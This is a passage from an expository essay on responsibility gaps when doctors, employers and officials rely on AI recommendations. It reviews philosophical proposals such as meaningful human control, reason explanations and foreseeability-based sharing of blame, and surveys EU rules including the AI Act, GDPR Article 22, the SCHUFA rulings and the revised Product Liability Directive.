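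### Diffusion that institutions can manage

Bleher and Braun also begin with the large number of people who might be responsible. They call the kind of system the hospital uses a "digital tumour board". A tumour board is a group of specialists, including oncologists, radiologists, pathologists and surgeons, who plan a cancer patient's treatment together. In 2017 Yang, Fasching and Tresp described a neural network to support this work. It scores the treatments and lists similar past cases.

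The network learned from doctors' past decisions, so a high score for surgery means roughly that doctors have tended to operate on patients with similar records. It is not direct evidence that those patients did well. A doctor who misunderstands this may rely too heavily on the score, and it is not obvious whether the doctor, the hospital or the developers should have prevented the misunderstanding.

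According to Bleher and Braun, the system spreads responsibility at three levels. At the causal level, investigators have to find out whether an error came from the data, the network or the way someone used it. At the moral level, they have to decide who, if anyone, acted wrongly. The network may have run as designed and the doctor may have used it correctly, yet the past records may have been biased. At the legal level, the patient needs to know whom she can ask for compensation. An answer at one level may not settle the others. Investigators might trace the harm to a shortage of heart patients in the records without finding that anyone was wrong to use them, and the hospital might still owe the patient compensation.

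Bleher and Braun see an opportunity when software disturbs the old division of responsibility. A hospital can replace that division with a fairer one, and a gap appears only if nobody does so. They propose better monitoring and control of the system, participation by patients and staff, and procedures for dealing with errors. These procedures would include ways to complain, to have harm acknowledged and perhaps to share its cost through a common fund.

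They conclude that how much explanation people need depends on the setting, and they do not insist that engineers make every network explainable. They discuss the philosopher Alex London's view that doctors' decisions are often hard to explain too, and that proof of a system's accuracy should come first.

Matthias could object that institutions can assign duties and costs but cannot make someone blameworthy by naming him. If the hospital declares the doctor responsible for every recommendation when he cannot check them, it has only chosen a scapegoat in advance. Bleher and Braun partly answer this, since they want to give people control along with responsibility. They also admit that no precaution can prevent every harm, and that taking responsibility always involves some "daring".

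Their argument therefore works best for failures that somebody could have prevented. If the hospital's developers and managers each left testing on rare patients to the other, a written agreement about who would do it might have prevented the injury. Even if it had not, the patient would have known whose work to question. If every reasonable test would have missed the fault, good management can ensure that she gets an explanation and compensation, but it cannot give her someone to blame.

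### Gaps that might be welcome

Danaher argues that people should sometimes accept a gap. He is concerned with tragic choices, in which obligations or values conflict and no decision can satisfy them all. For example, a doctor who can save either an 80-year-old patient or a 50-year-old one, but not both, may go on feeling that she failed the patient she did not save. Some philosophers would say that she has no duty to do the impossible, or that she should save whichever patient will gain more years of healthy life. Danaher answers with Williams's comparison, in which moral conflicts are like conflicting desires, not conflicting beliefs. If a man learns that his wedding was on a Saturday, he stops believing it was on a Friday. But if he wants to spend the summer both in Aruba and in New York, he may choose Aruba and still want New York.

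People who face a tragic choice can pretend that it was not tragic, take responsibility for it and live with the guilt, or delegate it. All three options have drawbacks. Those who take responsibility may be blamed unfairly, and delegation often moves the distress to someone else, as when Facebook employs people to look at disturbing posts all day. Danaher observes that a machine feels no distress, so it can relieve people of tragic choices with less harm, provided that nobody then insists on tracing the responsibility back to them. He recommends this only for tragic choices and reliable systems, and warns that people who delegate too much may lose their capacity for moral judgement.

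The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci thinks that delegation does not remove responsibility. If hospital managers let a machine divide a budget among treatments, he sees no reason why they should be less responsible than if they had divided it themselves. Danaher replies that delegating a choice can be blameless even when the choice itself is not. Two farmers who ask an arbitrator to divide a disputed field are not responsible for how he divides it. But the arbitrator can give his reasons, which a machine may be unable to do.

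Danaher also replies that people should not bear blame for tragic choices. But then the doctor with two patients never deserved blame, and a machine would only spare her undeserved guilt. Sparing her that guilt might still be worthwhile, but it would not show that losing genuine responsibility is good.

Organisations may also call a choice tragic to escape criticism. Rubel, Castro and Pham call this "agency laundering", and give the example of Facebook's response when its automated system allowed antisemitic advertising. Danaher wants organisations to discuss openly whether a choice is really tragic before they delegate it, and suggests that social insurance could compensate people who suffer unexpected harm. But he also thinks it is sometimes better to conceal how a system weighs competing values than to make the trade-offs explicit. A patient who did not get a ventilator might then never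 learn why.

His argument hardly applies to the hospital case. The doctor did not have to sacrifice one patient for another, and he still made the final decision, so the software did not relieve him of it.

*The value of responsibility gaps in algorithmic decision-making* (Munch, Mainz and Bjerring, 2023) extends the case for gaps beyond tragic choices. Munch and colleagues imagine a government choosing whether officials or an AI system should decide who qualifies for financial aid. The two are equally accurate, and both sometimes refuse people who should get the money. An official's error is bad for the applicant and also for the official, who is responsible for wrongdoing. Munch and colleagues conclude that the government has a reason to prefer the AI system, although other reasons may outweigh it.

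Being responsible for wrongdoing often has bad consequences for the wrongdoer, such as dismissal or a guilty conscience, but Munch and colleagues think it is also bad in itself. They ask the reader to imagine being the parent of Anna, who has died in a fight with Dora. One of the two attacked and the other only defended herself, and nobody except the parent will ever find the evidence that could show who the attacker was. The parent would still hope that it was not Anna. If this hope makes sense, wrongdoing can make a life worse even when nobody else knows of it. Unlike Danaher's argument, this one therefore applies to wrongdoers who feel no guilt, such as a racist recruiter who enjoys rejecting black applicants.

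One objection is that automation also stops people from being responsible for good decisions. Munch and colleagues reply that avoiding wrongdoing may matter more than doing right. Even if the two matter equally, they argue, people who usually decide badly are better off without the task. Suppose a right decision is worth 10 to the person who makes it and a wrong one is worth −10. Officials who are right four times in ten then have an expected value of (0.4 × 10) − (0.6 × 10) = −2 per decision, while automating the decision has a value of zero because nobody is responsible for it. But officials who are right nine times in ten have an expected value of 8, which is a reason to keep them. Even if a wrong decision counted twice as much as a right one, officials who were right more than two times in three would have a positive expected value.

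The argument is also weaker for honest mistakes. An official who decides carefully on misleading information may have done nothing a parent would be ashamed of. If the official was careless or prejudiced, the government could often train or replace him, and the applicant has a strong interest in knowing that he was at fault. Munch and colleagues acknowledge that responsibility helps people punish wrongdoers, prevent further errors, compensate victims and explain what happened. They also set aside whether a government can create a gap on purpose. If it automates decisions to spare its officials blame, it may become responsible for the errors itself.

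### Different meanings and real disagreements

Some of these writers disagree less than they seem to, because their claims can all be true of the same case. Suppose again that the hospital's system and its records software together produced a false score and that every reasonable test had missed the fault. Matthias would say that nobody is responsible, because nobody had the control that blame requires. Kiener would say that many people are responsible, because they owe the patient an answer. Bleher and Braun could add that the hospital is legally responsible if it must pay her compensation.

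Oimann and Tollon trace much of the remaining disagreement to whether facts about people or the practice of holding them responsible comes first. Among the seven authors they examined, they found none who both believes in gaps and puts practice first. This is suggestive, but the sample is small, and they classified authors largely by vocabulary, counting those who wrote of "control" or "autonomy" as putting facts first. The distinction also cannot explain every dispute. Himmelreich and Sparrow both start from facts about people but disagree about whether a commander is responsible for what an autonomous weapon does.

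Their disagreement is partly about whether controlling a risk is enough to make someone responsible for a particular harm, and redefining "responsible" will not settle that question. In the hospital case, the answer determines whether the patient can blame the developers for her injury or only for careless testing.

Philosophers also disagree about whether people need someone to blame once they have answers and compensation, and this affects what they recommend. Sparrow thinks a just war requires someone to be responsible for deaths, so he would forbid weapons that leave nobody responsible. Kiener would look for a fair way to make many people answer for the harm. Danaher would sometimes let the machine decide and have an insurance fund pay for it.

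## Ways to assign responsibility inside the workflow

A hospital can organise its work so that somebody is responsible for each decision, even if philosophers never agree on whether AI creates responsibility gaps. Four proposals would assign responsibility differently: to the doctor who approves a recommendation, to people who understand the system well enough to control it, to everyone who chose to build or use it, or to those who could have foreseen the harm.

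### A reviewer who knows the system's reasons

Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, argue that many important decisions need a human in the loop who knows the system's reasons. Their example is Herbert, a personnel manager whose company uses software to screen applicants for a management job. The software ranks April last because she is a black woman. If it also rejected her automatically, she might have nobody to blame, like the victim of a natural disaster, even though many people had built and used the software that harmed her. Baum and colleagues think justice requires someone who can admit the wrong and apologise. They also expect a manager who faces blame to decide more carefully.

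They doubt that the developers can usually fill this role. A developer who did not make the decision could be responsible only indirectly, through some earlier failure. With so many contributors, that failure may be hard to find, and even a well-tested system can go wrong when the features of a case combine in an unusual way. If the software were the least biased anyone could build, its developers would have done nothing wrong, even though it still treated a few applicants unfairly. A manager who sees each recommendation and can reject it is a much clearer candidate.

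Whether Herbert is really responsible depends on the knowledge condition, which Baum and colleagues put this way: a person is responsible for a decision only if she is "in a position to know the action under relevant descriptions". If Herbert follows accredited software that doesn't show its reasons, he knows that he is rejecting April but not that he is discriminating against her. If the software showed that her college, hobbies and postcode had counted against her, he might recognise that the college is historically black and the neighbourhood mostly black, and then check how the software had rated similar applicants.

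Explanations matter most when the reviewer and the system disagree. Suppose Herbert puts April among his top three candidates and the software does not. The software may be biased, or it may have detected that people with her qualifications soon leave for better jobs. Without an explanation, Herbert cannot tell which, so either choice would be arbitrary. Kempt and Nagel described much the same difficulty for doctors. Baum and colleagues conclude that a system without explanations is pointless when it agrees with the reviewer and undermines his responsibility when it disagrees, unless his own reasons are conclusive. The first claim is too strong, since agreement can give a reviewer good reason to be more confident. The second is more convincing, because although Herbert could sometimes follow his own judgment or the software's according to which had the better record, the records may be equally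 good, and it is often hard to know whether a past hiring decision was right.

The workflow must therefore include what Baum and colleagues call reason explanations, which state the few most relevant pieces of information that led to the recommendation, including any that were false. In the hospital, the software might have listed the size of the tumour and the patient's age as its main reasons for surgery. The doctor would then have seen that her weak heart, her most unusual feature, was not among them. If he had operated anyway, he would have known that the advice gave it little weight, and it would be fairer to blame him for the harm. But reasons alone might not be enough, because the software could have listed her heart condition without showing how few such patients were in the training records. The doctor would also need to know about the data.

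Baum and colleagues accept that some gaps may have to stay open, for instance when there is no time to read an explanation. The intensive care doctor who has only minutes to respond to a warning might therefore still have a sound excuse.

### Explanations that shift blame

*The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2022) argues that explaining an opaque system's decision after it is made can also direct blame at the wrong party. People judge one another partly by the reasons behind their actions, so a system that appears to give reasons may seem to deserve blame. Studies have already found that people blame software that makes bail decisions about as much as they blame human judges. If explanations strengthen this tendency, they could draw attention away from the developers.

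Explanations might also make the people subject to a decision seem to have more control over it than they do. An applicant might learn from a bank's software that she would have received a loan if she had offered more collateral, but this information is useless if she has nothing more to offer. Developers choose which explanation she sees, and Lima and colleagues worry that some will use this power to escape responsibility.

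Lima and colleagues based this argument on studies of related questions and did not test whether adding an explanation changes whom people blame. They also left the responsibility of users, such as Herbert or the doctor, to later work. But the worry applies to the hospital too, because developers could say that the doctor had the system's reasons on his screen and chose to ignore them.

This would be especially unfair if the explanation were wrong. Berber and Srećković (2023), in *When something goes wrong*, point out that explanation tools perform different calculations from the system they explain, so they cannot show exactly how it reached its decision. A tool might list the patient's heart condition as an important factor when it had barely affected the network's output. The doctor would then have a better excuse than if he had seen no explanation, because he had good reason to think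 the system had taken her condition into account. Baum and colleagues rule out invented reasons, but a hospital may find it hard to detect them. Lima and colleagues recommend using systems simple enough for people to understand directly, and testing with users and affected people before anyone relies on an explanation.

### The moral crumple zone

An organisation may also blame a reviewer who was not given an adequate explanation. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, examined several well-known accidents involving automated systems and the media coverage that followed. She introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who is blamed for a failure they had little control over. EPIC, an organisation that promotes ethnography, explains that a car's crumple zone protects the driver, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technology while the operator takes the blame.

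In *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision-making*, Smith, Birchley and Ives think doctors who use AI are already in this position. They quote an IBM consultant who said that Watson for Oncology, a system that ranked cancer treatments, made recommendations and did not decide what a doctor should do. Developers who describe their products this way leave the doctor responsible for any mistake. They also tell her to check the output of a system sold for its ability to find things she cannot. She is at fault whether she follows a wrong recommendation or rejects a right one.

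Lawton, Porter and Habli (2025), in *Avoiding the AI ‘Off-Switch’*, call such a doctor a "liability sink", after the heat sink that draws heat away from an engine or computer chip. In their project, British doctors held mock consultations with actors about diabetes treatment and caesarean sections. The researchers imitated AI tools of several designs, and each doctor tried three of six arrangements, one of which had no AI. Afterwards, the doctors widely agreed that they would be liable if a patient came to harm, and one said, "I am wholly liable." By contrast, in an Alan Turing Institute survey that Lawton and colleagues cite, only 30% of doctors clearly understood who was responsible for an error made with AI.

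The doctors generally preferred a tool that gave them relevant facts, such as the risk that a patient's womb would rupture, without recommending a treatment. Lawton and colleagues advise hospitals to use only tools of this kind until product liability law makes developers share the cost of errors. In the breast cancer case, such a tool might have shown how often each treatment caused complications in patients with weak hearts and how few patients the figures came from, leaving the doctor to compare the treatments himself.

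This arrangement gives the doctor more control over the decision he is responsible for. But the study measured doctors' preferences and expectations in simulations, so it does not show that real patients would do better. Smith and colleagues also observe that a probability can be as opaque as a recommendation. If the doctor could not tell how the tool had calculated the risk of surgery, he would face much the same problem as before.

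### Meaningful human control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, agree that putting a person in the loop is not enough. Someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on may have neither the information nor the options to change what happens. Someone else may be able to intervene without understanding what the system can do. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from debates about autonomous weapons, where many governments and campaigners supported it without a detailed theory of what it meant.

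Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend Fischer and Ravizza's idea of guidance control from a person's own actions to actions carried out through a machine, and set two necessary conditions:

- **Tracking:** the system must be able to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in the environment where it operates.
- **Tracing:** the system's design must always make it possible to trace the outcome of its operations back to at least one person along the chain of design and operation.

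The tracing condition, as Lima and colleagues summarise it, requires a person who understands what the system can do and what effects it may have in the world, so a signature on a form is not enough. The person could be a designer, a manager or a user, and does not have to approve every output. Baum and colleagues are less optimistic that anyone can be responsible for a fully autonomous system, but they think their own proposal may be one way to achieve meaningful human control.

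The hospital's system seems to fail the tracking condition. The staff had a strong moral reason to avoid operations that a patient's heart could not withstand, so this patient's heart condition was relevant. But the network had been trained on data from too few similar patients to respond to it properly.

The tracing condition is harder to judge. The doctor chose the operation and understood its dangers, but not the limits of the software. The developers knew what was in the training records but may have known little about treating cancer patients with heart disease. Berber and Srećković call this mutual ignorance "two-way nescience". In their example, a judge does not know how a risk score depends on the data, and the developer does not know how courts work.

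To meet the condition, the hospital could appoint a senior doctor to study the training data and test results and decide which patients the system is suitable for. She might tell her colleagues not to use it for patients with serious heart disease. If she approved it for them without checking, the harm could be traced to someone who had the time and knowledge to prevent it. She would also need the authority to restrict the system, or the hospital would only have created another crumple zone.

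The two conditions are most useful before a hospital starts to use a system. If an inquiry later finds that nobody had meaningful control, naming someone responsible will not change that. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven warn that holding people legally responsible without the relevant kind of control may be unfair and difficult to enforce in court. The inquiry could still ask who put the system into use without checking the conditions, and whether that person should have known better.

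### Accepting responsibility without being to blame

Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023) propose in *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* that people voluntarily take on responsibility that nobody strictly deserves. They imagine a radiologist who suspects that a tumour is malignant, while an AI system with a better record than his is highly confident that it is benign. He has disagreed with it several times before and been wrong, so he does not recommend a biopsy. The tumour is malignant and the patient dies. They think he may have some ordinary responsibility as the system's user, but that blaming him for everything would be unfair because he and the system reached the result together.

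They would divide the remaining responsibility according to people's roles. Doctors and hospitals should explain recommendations to patients and answer for harm that has already happened. Developers should anticipate where errors will occur and work to prevent them from recurring. While there was still time, the radiologist might apologize to the patient and explain that he had relied on technology that rarely makes mistakes and that this had caused grave harm. The hospital might help with medical and financial losses even without malpractice, and the developers would use the error to improve the system.

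Lang and colleagues rely on Kiener's argument that people can take on responsibility by saying that they do. For example, someone might say "it was my fault" to settle a dispute when nobody can tell who was at fault. Ordinarily, this would be generous but not required. But they apply the philosopher Shlomo Cohen's idea of "forced supererogation", in which a person must choose between an especially praiseworthy act and one that is wrong but blameless. They think it is wrong to refuse responsibility because everyone involved chose to build or use an opaque system knowing that it would sometimes make errors nobody could explain. Refusing could also make developers callous and encourage doctors to approve recommendations without thinking.

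Lang and colleagues say that people who use opaque AI are culpably ignorant of how it works, while those who reject it are culpably ignorant of what it could have told them. If this ignorance is culpable, these people may deserve some blame, and accepting responsibility is less generous than it looks. But if they had no better choice, it is unclear why their ignorance is culpable.

A more basic objection is that nobody can become blameworthy by declaration. If a doctor confesses to a colleague's mistake, the colleague still made it. Lang and colleagues can largely accept this, since they say that the people who take on this responsibility are not to blame. A declaration can, however, create a duty, as a promise does. If the hospital undertakes to pay for an injured patient's care, it owes her the money even if nobody did wrong. But people can only promise what they are able to do. Lang and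 colleagues say that nobody can find out why an opaque system misread a particular mammogram or instruct it not to misread similar ones. The developers can therefore promise to keep testing and retraining the system, but not to prevent the same error from recurring.

It also matters who makes the declaration. If a hospital required its doctors to accept responsibility for the software as a condition of employment, their acceptance would not be an act of generosity. Berber and Srećković warn that if nobody specifies how people and machines share responsibility, the people who work with the machine may become the "default culprits". Staff could also use the machine as an excuse for their own negligence.

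Doctors might fear that an apology would lead to a lawsuit. Lang and colleagues reply that a more accurate system should reduce total errors, and with them doctors' overall liability. This may reassure a hospital, but an individual doctor who apologizes could still be sued.

In the breast cancer case, the proposal would give the patient an apology, an explanation of why the doctor followed the ranking, and help with the cost of her care. The developers would look for more records of patients with weak hearts. But unlike the radiologist, the people involved may also have ordinary faults to answer for. The hospital would still need an inquiry, because if the doctor, the managers and the developers all accepted responsibility at once, their joint apology might hide that the managers had never asked how the system performed on rare patients.

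### Dividing responsibility by foresight

Smith and colleagues propose dividing responsibility between doctors and developers according to what each could foresee. They adopt two conditions from the bioethicist Giuliana Fuscaldo, under which people are responsible for a consequence only if they acted voluntarily and could reasonably have foreseen it. Developers clearly act voluntarily, because nobody forces them to make medical software. Doctors may have less freedom, because the British body that advises on treatments might endorse a system, the hospital might buy it, and the doctor's insurer and patient might expect her to use it.

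Developers also know that any system will sometimes be wrong and that doctors will not catch every mistake. They may be unable to predict a particular output from a system that keeps learning, but they can predict that some outputs will be unpredictable. Smith and colleagues call such outputs "foreseeably unforeseeable". Developers therefore have a duty of care to look for likely harms, reduce the risks and explain why they consider any remaining risks acceptable. Warning users that the system may be wrong does not fulfil the whole duty, because a doctor may be unable to tell when it is wrong.

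Smith and colleagues illustrate this with a program that predicted which patients with pneumonia were likely to die. It predicted a lower risk for those who also had asthma, because doctors usually sent them to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. Nobody used the program on patients, but a doctor in a crowded hospital might have trusted it and sent someone with asthma home. Smith and colleagues would hold the developers responsible for supplying misleading information and the doctor responsible for acting on it when she should have known better.

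Smith and colleagues want developers and clinicians to agree on criteria for dividing responsibility before they use a system, and then apply them when something goes wrong. Each party's share would vary from case to case. They also want independent clinicians to examine the system and publish what they find. It would often be impossible to discover which programmer caused an error, so the company would bear the developers' share collectively. Developers and clinicians could also pool money to compensate patients.

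It is hard to say how specific the foresight must be. Every manufacturer knows that some of its products will fail, but people do not usually think this knowledge alone makes the manufacturer blameworthy for each failure. Matthias denies that a known error rate settles responsibility for a particular error, and Baum and colleagues think that developers who built the best possible system have done nothing wrong. Smith and colleagues accept that developers may protect themselves from liability for a foreseeable risk by reducing it. Their account may therefore leave nobody to blame when every reasonable precaution fails.

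Responsibility is easier to assign in the breast cancer case, because the danger to patients with weak hearts was specific and foreseeable. The developers would bear a large share unless they had given the hospital a clear warning. The managers would bear some if they had received that warning and not passed it on. The doctor's share would depend on what he could have discovered, but he knew that his patient was unusual. A prior agreement could have required the developers to report how many patients of each kind they had used, and the doctors to seek a second opinion on any patient unlike those patients.

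### AI agents that take many steps

All four proposals are easiest to apply when a system makes one recommendation and a person makes one decision. But AI agents can carry out long series of steps with little supervision. Lawton and colleagues describe medical agents that monitor patients' records, identify problems and suggest solutions without waiting for a request. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026) reviews research on how one person oversees a network of agents. One agent's output often becomes another's input, so an error can spread and become difficult to detect or attribute to anyone. The person may also receive so many plausible options and intermediate results that he starts to approve them without really checking.

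Suppose the hospital replaced its system with three agents. The first collects a patient's records, the second ranks the treatments, and the third drafts the order for surgery. The first agent misses a heart scan because another hospital holds it. The doctor must approve the order, but the file looks complete to him. In Baum and colleagues' terms, he knows that he is approving surgery but not that he is doing so on the basis of an incomplete record. Even an accurate account of why the second agent ranked surgery first would not reveal the missing scan.

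The hospital could ask the doctor to approve every step, but this might not help much. Suppose a task has 20 steps and each is correct 99% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all 20 are correct is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, so nearly one task in five contains an error. A doctor who checked every step would find a mistake in only about one step in a hundred, and would find it hard to stay alert. Explaining each step might make this worse. Ahmed and colleagues cite research suggesting that too much explanation can tire people and make them rely on the system more.

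Lawton and colleagues' mock consultations included a modest version of this problem, in which an AI tool talked with the patient before the doctor joined. One doctor found the record of that conversation too wordy to help. Another disagreed with the tool's conclusion and felt less confident for the rest of the consultation. These are individual reactions, but they suggest that a doctor who joins at the end may struggle to judge what happened earlier.

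A doctor's approval still makes sense for the few steps that could do serious and irreversible harm, such as an operation. Before approving, the doctor should see where the important facts came from and which records the agents could not find. For the other steps, meaningful human control is a better model because it does not depend on a person approving each one. Under that model, someone who understands how the agents pass information to one another would have a duty to test the whole chain, since testing each agent separately could miss the lost scan. If the agents came from different companies, the hospital would also need an agreement on who tests the connections between them.

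There is little direct evidence about how well these approaches work. Ahmed and colleagues collected earlier research and proposed a model for others to test, so they cannot say how often errors spread between agents in real hospitals.

A hospital could combine the proposals, because they address different parts of the four gaps that Santoni de Sio and Mecacci identified.

| Proposal | Culpability | Moral accountability | Public accountability | Active responsibility |
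|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop with reasons | Makes it fairer to blame the reviewer if the reasons are accurate and there is time to use them | Helps the reviewer explain the decision to the patient | Helps with single decisions but may not reveal wider failures | Helps the reviewer question the system |
| Meaningful human control | Ensures that someone had enough control, if both conditions hold | Identifies someone who understands the system | Gives officials someone to question | Requires designers and managers to maintain control |
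| Shared acceptance of responsibility | Does not make anyone blameworthy | Gives the patient an answer and an apology | Helps if the hospital and developers also answer publicly | Creates duties that people are able to fulfil |
| Division by foreseeability | Covers foreseeable harm but may leave a gap for the rest | Clarifies what each party must explain | Helps if independent reviewers publish their findings | Gives developers a duty of care |

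## What the law requires of makers, employers and users

A court that hears the breast cancer patient's claim must decide it, even if nobody can agree on who was morally to blame. It can because legal responsibility does not always depend on blame. Legislators can make a company pay for a defective product even when nobody was careless, and they can require precautions before anyone gets hurt. The European Union does both, and several of its rules deal directly with decisions people make with the help of software.

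### Human oversight under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 attaches its heaviest duties to "high-risk" systems. Some systems are high-risk because their use is listed in Annex III to the Act, which includes hiring, credit scoring and decisions on welfare benefits. Others are high-risk because they belong to products that need an outside safety assessment under separate EU laws. Software that recommends treatments is a medical device under one of those laws, so the hospital's system is almost certainly high-risk for the second reason.

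*Article 14*, in the European Commission's online edition of the amended Act, requires developers to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse it. The developer must also help the overseer stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends. Such an overseer is close to the informed reviewer whom Baum and colleagues want, although the article does not require the system to give its reasons for each recommendation. If the developers hid how few patients with weak hearts were in the training records, they would probably breach the article, because the doctor could not understand the system's most important limit.

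The hospital is a "deployer", an organisation that uses a system under its own authority. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and must support them. They must also monitor the system, suspend it if it appears dangerous, and report serious incidents. A hospital that made a powerless doctor its moral crumple zone would therefore break the law itself. The article does not mention time, so a regulator would have to decide whether a doctor with two minutes for each case has the necessary support.

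*Article 27* in the European Commission's edition also requires public bodies, private providers of public services, and some banks and insurers to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use certain systems. They must describe who is likely to be affected, what could go wrong, how people will oversee the system, and how anyone can complain. A tax authority that scored benefit claims, as in the Dutch childcare benefits case, would have to do this. The hospital would not, because the duty covers only listed uses.

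Two rights of people affected by a decision are also limited to the listed uses. Deployers must tell them that a high-risk system is involved, and the European Commission's *Article 86* entitles them to a clear explanation of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. Someone refused a bank loan therefore has more rights under the AI Act than a patient whose operation a computer ranked first. National law on informed consent may give the patient some of the information that the Act does not.

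### What applies in December 2026

Most of these duties are not yet in effect. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Medical devices are among the products with the later deadline, according to the National Law Review.

| Duty or right | Who must comply | Date | Hospital's system |
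|---|---|---|---|
| Support for staff's AI literacy | Developers and deployers | Since 2 February 2025, in weaker form since 27 July 2026 | Covered now |
| Design for human oversight | Developers | 2 December 2027 for listed uses, 2 August 2028 for regulated products | Covered from August 2028 |
| Competent overseers and monitoring | Deployers | Same dates | Covered from August 2028 |
| Fundamental-rights impact assessment | Mainly public bodies and providers of public services | 2 December 2027 | Not covered |
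| Explanation of a decision | Deployers | Formally since 2 August 2026 | Not covered |

Legislators did not postpone the right to an explanation, but they did postpone the rules that classify systems as high-risk. It is doubtful whether anyone can rely on the right before those rules apply in December 2027.

Until August 2028, the hospital's main duty among these is to help its staff learn about AI. Under the amended text, employers need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

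Some systems may remain exempt from the high-risk duties for much longer. If the developers sell the first copy before August 2028 and never significantly change the design, the duties do not apply to any copy of that model, including those sold later. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030. A patient's protection could therefore depend on whether her hospital counts as a public authority and when the developers first sold the software. The Commission may also relax particular duties for regulated products where other safety laws already give equal protection, and it must specify these cases by August 2027.

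### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Such a decision is lawful only if it is necessary for a contract, if legislation authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Where an organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can at least give her own view, contest the decision, and demand that a human intervene.

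The word "solely" seems to exclude any decision that a person signs. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed that exclusion in a dispute about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. The agency disclosed her score and roughly how it calculated scores, but kept the details secret. It said its clients made the actual decisions.

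In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that a credit agency makes an automated decision when it calculates a person's score, if the lender "draws strongly" on that score. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The CJEU wanted to prevent a gap in legal protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the agency would not have to explain the score to OQ, the loan applicant, and the bank could not explain it because it did not know how the agency had calculated it. The CJEU left the German court to check whether national law validly authorised the scoring.

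The Court ruled on explanations again in 2025. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) describes the case, in which an Austrian customer failed an automated credit check for a €10-a-month phone contract although her credit score was good. The judges held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result. A company that claims trade secrecy must let a regulator or court weigh that claim against the customer's right to know.

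It is unclear whether the same reasoning covers the hospital. According to DataGuidance's *Hamburg*, Hamburg's data protection commissioner drew a comparison between credit agencies and AI systems that prepare decisions. If the hospital's records showed that doctors almost never departed from the ranking, the patient could argue that the score was the real decision. If that argument succeeded, the hospital would need her explicit consent or a suitable law, because the system uses health data. But the judges were worried about two organisations that could each deny making the decision, whereas this doctor worked for the hospital, examined the patient and had his own view.

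The SCHUFA test also measures something different from moral control. Doctors might almost always agree with a system because they approve its output without thinking, or because they check it carefully and find it correct. The rate of agreement is high in both cases, but the difference between them matters a great deal for blame.

Article 22 may change. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objects that under the Commission's reform proposal the rule would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that the member states' early compromise text appeared to drop that change. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The existing rule applies until they agree a final text with Parliament.

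### Compensation without fault

None of these rules makes it easy for an injured patient to get compensation. The most important change on compensation is the revised Product Liability Directive (Directive (EU) 2024/2853), which covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product and its developer as a manufacturer. The injured person must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered harm and that the defect caused it, but not that the developer was careless.

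A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, its foreseeable uses and how it interacts with other products. It is foreseeable that a hospital will use cancer software for patients with weak hearts, so the patient would have a good argument that the software was defective if it failed to allow for weak hearts and gave no warning about them.

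Several provisions help with opaque systems:

- If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets.
- If the developer does not disclose it, the court must presume that the product was defective.
- The court must also presume a defect if the product breached mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm.
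- If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, she need only show that a defect, or its causal link to the injury, is likely.

The developer can try to rebut each presumption. It can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states may restrict this defence. The defence fails if the defect was discoverable, even if only by tests that a reasonable company would not have run. In the case where the hospital's system and its records software together produced a false score, a developer might therefore have to pay even though every reasonable test had missed the fault.

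The directive also keeps a developer fully liable to the patient when a defect and another person's mistake, such as the doctor's, both contributed to the injury. The developer may later claim a share from the hospital under national law, but the patient does not have to wait for that dispute to be resolved.

The 1985 directive still applies to older products, but it left unclear whether software on its own counted as a product. The new directive covers only death, physical and medically recognised psychological injury, damage to property and loss of data, so an applicant such as April, whom biased software ranked last for a job, cannot use it to claim lost wages.

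The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, might have helped people whose claims depend on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume a causal link between a defendant's fault and the system's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and it did so later that year. People with such claims must therefore rely on national liability rules and on laws against discrimination.

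### A legal right to be heard

Compensation comes after harm, but the law also gives some people a chance to influence how an organisation uses an AI system before harm occurs. These rights vary in strength.

The weakest of these is a right to information. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before making them subject to a high-risk system, but the AI Act does not require employers to ask for their opinion. It is also unclear whether a doctor who uses a system is "subject" to it. Information can still be useful. Turki (2026) reports in *Digitaler Omnibus* that, according to a European Trade Union Institute study, the proposed GDPR reform would weaken employees' data rights, which Uber drivers have used to defend their position as workers.

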